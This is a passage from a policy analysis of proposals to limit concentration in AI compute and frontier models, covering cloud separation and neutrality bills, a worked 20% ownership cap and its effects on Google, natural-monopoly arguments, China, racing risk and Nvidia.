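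Ramzanali sets no minimum size, arguing that few small businesses sell cloud infrastructure and that new entrants should meet the same standards. He responds to the complaint that a forced split would punish shareholders by arguing that Amazon's owners would receive money or shares for the cloud business, and that some investors think the two parts would be worth more apart.

The sample bill excludes private clouds, meaning computing infrastructure that a company uses only for itself. This spares thousands of ordinary businesses with their own servers, but it also leaves out Meta, as Ramzanali acknowledges. Because of the exclusion, Google could comply either by selling DeepMind or by keeping it and no longer renting out chips. If about half of Google's chips serve cloud customers, the second option would take some 2.5 million H100e off the rental market. SpaceX could likewise stop renting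 capacity to Anthropic and Google. Congress could prevent this by including large private clouds, as Jayapal's framework seems to do.

The bill would also require cloud companies to give similar customers the same prices, quality and access, whether or not they own or have invested in those customers. They could not put their partners first when capacity is short. FTC staff found that one large cloud company had given a start-up lower priority for leading chips in order to serve a developer it had partnered with.

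Some of these rules could slow the construction of data centres. The bill bans discounts for customers who promise to spend a certain amount, though Britain's CMA examined such discounts and cleared them. Without the discounts, developers would have less reason to sign the long contracts that help cloud companies borrow money to build.

*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) applies the same idea to companies that sell access to their models. Its main example is the coding start-up Windsurf. In June 2025, after reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf, Anthropic told the start-up that it would lose direct access to some Claude models within five days. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI." Anthropic was also building its own coding tool, Claude Code.

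The sample law would make it illegal for a seller to discriminate unreasonably between similar customers, including its own products. Suppose a developer can handle 100 million requests a day. Its own coding tool needs 60 million, and outside tools need 90 million. Today the developer could serve its own tool in full and leave 40 million for the others. Under a neutral rule, every tool might get two-thirds of what it needs: 40 million for the developer's own tool and 60 million for the others. Sellers could still offer faster service at a higher price and could refuse to serve criminals or companies controlled by foreign adversaries.

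A neutrality rule makes a large company less dangerous to its customers but does not make it smaller. Companies could also dispute whether two customers are similar enough to require equal treatment. Anthropic might argue that a company about to join OpenAI differs from an independent start-up, and a regulator or court would have to decide.

The five proposals would leave Google with quite different businesses:

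| Proposal | What Google could keep |
|---|---|
| Jayapal's framework | Its data centres or its AI models, with search in a separate company |
| Sanders's bill | Its data centres, chips and models together, half publicly owned and separate from search |
| Ramzanali's cloud bill | Its cloud or its AI models, or both if it stopped renting out computing |
| Ramzanali and Rajan's neutrality law | Everything, but outside customers would get equal terms |
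| Data-centre moratorium | Everything, but it could build no new AI data centres |

### Writing a percentage cap

No bill or published proposal appears to set a maximum percentage of AI compute or frontier model supply that one company may hold. The percentages in these texts define control or public ownership. Drafters would therefore have to write a cap from scratch, and the table gives one possible version.

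| Element | Rule in this example |
|---|---|
| Limit | 20% of the world's AI compute |
| Numerator | AI chips owned by the company and any company it controls, in H100e |
| Denominator | All AI chips delivered worldwide, measured on the same date |
| Leases | Chips count for the tenant, not the owner, if the tenant has exclusive use for most of their working life |
| Minority stakes | An investor that is also a major supplier counts its percentage of the developer's chips |
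| Trigger | Being over the limit for two quarters in a row |
| Exceptions | Rivals retiring old chips; purchases from a failed company, for two years |
| Remedy | Add no chips until back under the limit, and sell the excess after two years |

The Fed's method for its liabilities cap, which averages two year-end totals, would overstate companies' shares of compute because the world's stock is growing so fast. The world had about 6.7 million H100e at the end of 2024 and 20 million a year later, an average of 13.3 million. Google's 5 million would be 37.5% of that average, compared with 25% of the true total. Even a total that is one quarter old would overstate shares. A stock that triples each year grows by about 32% a quarter, so a company with exactly 20% would appear to have 26%.

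The regulator would need quarterly figures from both buyers and sellers of chips so that it could check one set against the other. The abandoned export rule would have required lists of chips by facility twice a year, so such reports seem feasible for the largest owners.

The rule on leases determines which company a rented chip counts for. Without it, Google could sell chips to an investment firm, rent them back and keep offering them to customers without counting them toward its share. But the rule also makes it easy for Google to lower its share without selling chips. If it leased 1 million H100e to Anthropic for most of their working life, its share would fall to 20%. Anthropic would decide how to use those chips, but Google would still run the buildings and could, at least physically, switch them off. A stricter rule could count such chips for both companies.

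Counting a developer's chips in proportion to the owner's stake avoids a sudden jump in the owner's total when the stake reaches 25%. Microsoft owned 24% of OpenAI in September 2026. If OpenAI had rented all of its 1.74 million H100e from other suppliers, Microsoft would count about 420,000 of them, and its share would rise from 17.5% to 19.6%. Counting all of them would raise its share to 26%, and only then would Microsoft break the law.

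### What a 20% cap would do to Google

On the end-2025 estimates, only Google would exceed a 20% cap. It owned 5 million of the world's 20 million H100 equivalents, and the limit would be 4 million.

Google could sell chips equivalent to 1 million H100s (1 million H100e) to other companies. At the price implied by Anthropic's order for TPUs, the sale would be worth about $15 billion, or less for older chips. That is about 8% of what Alphabet plans to spend on capital projects in 2026. But almost 4 million of Google's H100e are TPUs, which most developers' software does not run on without changes, and this would make the sale harder.

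A sale might also do little to spread ownership. Microsoft could buy up to 500,000 H100e before reaching the limit, and Amazon could buy the rest. Google, Microsoft and Amazon would still own 11 million between them, and the HHI would fall by only about 60 points. Scrapping chips would be worse because it would also shrink the total. Google would have to destroy 1.25 million to reach 20%, leaving it with 3.75 million of 18.75 million.

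Or Google could stop growing until everyone else caught up. Its 5 million would equal 20% once the other owners' 15 million had grown to 20 million. If a company has share *s*, the cap is *c*, and everyone else's compute multiplies by *g* each year, the wait in years is

ln[*s*(1 − *c*) / *c*(1 − *s*)] / ln *g*

With a share of 25%, a cap of 20% and annual tripling, the wait is ln(4/3) / ln 3 = 0.26 years, or about three months. The wait depends heavily on Google's share, which is uncertain. It would be less than six weeks at 22% and more than four months at 27%.

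A stricter cap would stop several companies at once, which would slow the growth in total compute that each needs before it can expand again. The table assumes that owners below the cap keep tripling their compute and that the others grow only as far as the cap allows.

| Cap | Owners above it at the end of 2025 | How long Google would have to wait |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | None | No wait |
| 20% | Google | 3 months |
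| 15% | Google, Microsoft | 8 months |
| 10% | Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta | 16 months |

The 10% cap that works for banks would be severe for AI computing power. To meet it, the companies outside the four largest would have to increase their combined computing power from 6.75 million to 30 million H100 equivalents in 16 months, and many of them already struggle to borrow.

A 20% cap would continue to limit Google after the three months, so it is stricter than the rapid growth of compute makes it look. From then on, Google could own at most one H100e for every four that others owned, and its compute could grow only as fast as theirs. Suppose that without a cap Google's compute multiplied by 3.5 each year and everyone else's by 3. Google's share would be nearly 35% after three years. A 30% cap would have restricted nobody at the start, but it would have stopped Google's share from rising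 after about 20 months. The argument for setting a cap early is that companies can comply more easily before they have ordered the chips that would put them over it.

Neither limit would restrict the frontier developers for some time. OpenAI used about 9% of the chips delivered by the end of 2025. If its compute kept growing fourfold a year while the world's tripled, it would take nearly three years to reach 20%, even if every chip it rented counted as its own.

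### Do frontier models tend towards monopoly?

An industry is a natural monopoly if one company can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more can. Frontier models have some features of a natural monopoly, because training costs a great deal and serving each extra customer costs much less. If training costs *F* and serving all customers costs *V*, one company spends *F* + *V*, and two companies with equally good models spend 2*F* + *V*. If training cost $5 billion and serving cost $20 billion, a second company would raise the industry's costs by 20%, from $25 billion to $30 billion.

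Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek argued in a 2023 paper for the Brookings Institution that the market for the most capable models would tend towards natural monopoly. If they are right, a cap on one company's share of that market would force society to pay for the same training several times. They wanted antitrust authorities to keep the market open to challengers and stop a monopoly from spreading into the businesses that use models, but they did not propose breaking up the leader. They also wanted quality and safety standards for the most capable systems.

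The market has not moved towards a single seller since then. Ramzanali and Rajan cite estimates by the investment firm Menlo Ventures of business spending on access to models. OpenAI received about half of it at the end of 2023. In 2025, Anthropic received 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% and Meta 8%. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, which is a reason for some caution about the exact figures, but the leader has clearly changed.

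However, the evidence against natural monopoly is weaker than it looks. Those four companies accounted for 96% of the spending, which gives an HHI of more than 2,800, well above the US agencies' threshold for a highly concentrated market. OpenAI and Anthropic were also losing billions of dollars. Several companies can survive in a natural monopoly while investors cover their losses, and some may disappear when that funding ends.

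Ramzanali and Rajan add that a market whose leader keeps changing could still be a "serial monopoly", in which each new leader has great power for a few months over the companies that build on its models. They also doubt that the leader would keep changing if models became better than people at improving models.

All of this concerns the supply of models, and it applies less to a cap on compute. A 20% limit would have allowed 4 million H100e at the end of 2025, more than twice what OpenAI used. Even if training favours very large developers, one could grow a long way before reaching the cap. The argument is stronger against a cap on market share for models, where neutrality rules seem a better fit.

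### Competition with China and building abroad

Critics could object that a cap would hold back American companies while Chinese ones kept growing, but the present gap is large. Chinese customers owned a little over 5% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, or about 1 million H100e. Even adding the highest estimate for smuggled chips would bring their total to 2.6 million, well below the 4 million that a 20% cap would allow Google alone.

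How much computing power the United States would lose depends on who buys the chips that Google does not. If other companies buy them all, the total hardly changes. The largest possible loss from Google's three-month pause is about 1.7 million H100e, the amount Google would have added by tripling at the same rate as everyone else. That is about 6% of what the world would have had by then. A 10% cap could cause a far larger loss, since it would stop four of the most capable builders for months.

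Supporters of stricter regulation also cite national security. Ramzanali argues that an inefficient cloud market weakens American leadership in AI, and that relying heavily on a few providers lets a single failure ground flights or halt government services. A cap on ownership would only partly address that dependence, because two companies could each own 20% of the world's chips and still run most of one country's services.

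A national cap might also push companies to build overseas. If it counted only chips in the United States, Google could put its next data centre in Norway and stay within the limit. The worked cap avoids this by counting a company's chips worldwide.

A company could still try to avoid a cap by becoming foreign, since a rule can treat foreign firms more leniently, as the bank liabilities cap does. For tax purposes, the Sanders bill would treat a foreign company that took over an American AI business as American if the business's former shareholders owned more than half of the foreign company. It would also do so if the foreign company's managers were mainly in the United States and the company did significant business there. A compute cap could use the same rule. It could also apply to any company that buys American chips, since the government already controls their export.

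The law would not cover foreign companies with no American owners, chips or customers, which today are mostly Chinese companies using Chinese chips. Other governments would have to adopt a similar cap to limit those companies, and China has little reason to do so while its companies are far below 20%.

### Would more developers mean more racing?

Some people who worry about dangerous AI would prefer fewer developers. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman explain why in *Racing to the Precipice*, which uses a mathematical model of teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Adding teams can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill, because each team has less chance of winning safely.

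A cap that spread compute among more companies could therefore make an accident more likely. In the model, the danger also grows when teams know more about each other's capabilities. A compute cap needs a register of who has which chips. Publishing the register would help outsiders check that the rule was working, but it would also show each developer how close its rivals were. To limit that risk, the regulator could publish shares late or only in broad ranges.

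Jayapal's office says the few billionaires and companies that control AI are already "locked in a dangerous race to the bottom". If so, keeping the market concentrated does little for safety, and how the companies behave matters more. Her framework would require high-risk systems to pass tests in isolated government facilities before release and would let federal inspectors order an emergency shutdown. Rules like these work with three developers or thirty, though inspectors can watch three more closely.

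A 20% cap on ownership would not necessarily create new developers. Google's spare chips could go to Anthropic, strengthening an existing developer, or to a cloud company that rented them to OpenAI. The number of serious competitors depends much more on how many companies can afford to train a frontier model. The cap's main safety benefit is that it would make it harder for one company to gather so much compute that nobody else, including governments, could check or match what it built.

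In 2026, AI companies suggested another way to ease the race when they asked for an antitrust exemption so that they could slow development together. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging", a reference to the barriers companies build to keep competitors out.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids competitors to agree to restrict output, and a joint promise by AI companies not to train larger models could look like such an agreement. Any company may slow down by itself, but it would then fall behind the others, which a joint slowdown would prevent.

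The administration's suspicion is reasonable too. If the leaders all slowed down and newcomers had to do the same, everyone would keep their current position, much as under a building moratorium. The leaders could also save billions of dollars in training costs while charging the same prices. If newcomers did not have to slow down, the agreement would do little to protect the leaders' position, and they would soon abandon it as others caught up.

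Congress could reduce the risk by allowing only agreements that the government supervises, as it did in the Defense Production Act. The act protects companies from antitrust liability when they carry out voluntary agreements that the government has approved for national defence, and officials used this protection during the Covid-19 pandemic. An approved agreement on AI could cover safety tests or the size of training runs but exclude prices and customers. A compute cap set by law would need no antitrust exemption, because companies that obey a statute are not conspiring. But a cap slows only the largest owner, so it would do little for companies that want everyone to slow down.

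### Nvidia would be untouched

A limit on owning compute would not restrict Nvidia, which supplied about 65.5% of the compute shipped in the last quarter of 2025 but sells its chips instead of keeping them. A 20% cap on owners could help Nvidia, because the only company over the limit would be Google, whose TPUs are the strongest alternative to Nvidia's chips. If Google had to pause adding compute, it would order fewer TPUs unless it found outside buyers, as it has with Anthropic.

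Capping Nvidia's share of sales would be much more disruptive. If its competitors didn't increase supply, Nvidia would have to cut shipments by 77% to bring its share down to 30%, and the compute shipped worldwide would fall by half. Competitors could eventually fill some of the gap by taking over Nvidia's production slots at TSMC and the memory makers, but designing a competitive chip takes years, and so does moving customers' software to it.

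Jayapal's framework would limit part of Nvidia's power. The ban on cross-holdings would presumably force Nvidia to sell its stakes in developers, including OpenAI, and it could not develop its own AI models. It would still decide who received scarce chips first. Ramzanali's neutrality rule for cloud companies, which stops them from favouring partners when supply is short, could also apply to chip sales. Nvidia would then keep its 65.5% share but lose one of the main ways to use it against a customer's rivals.
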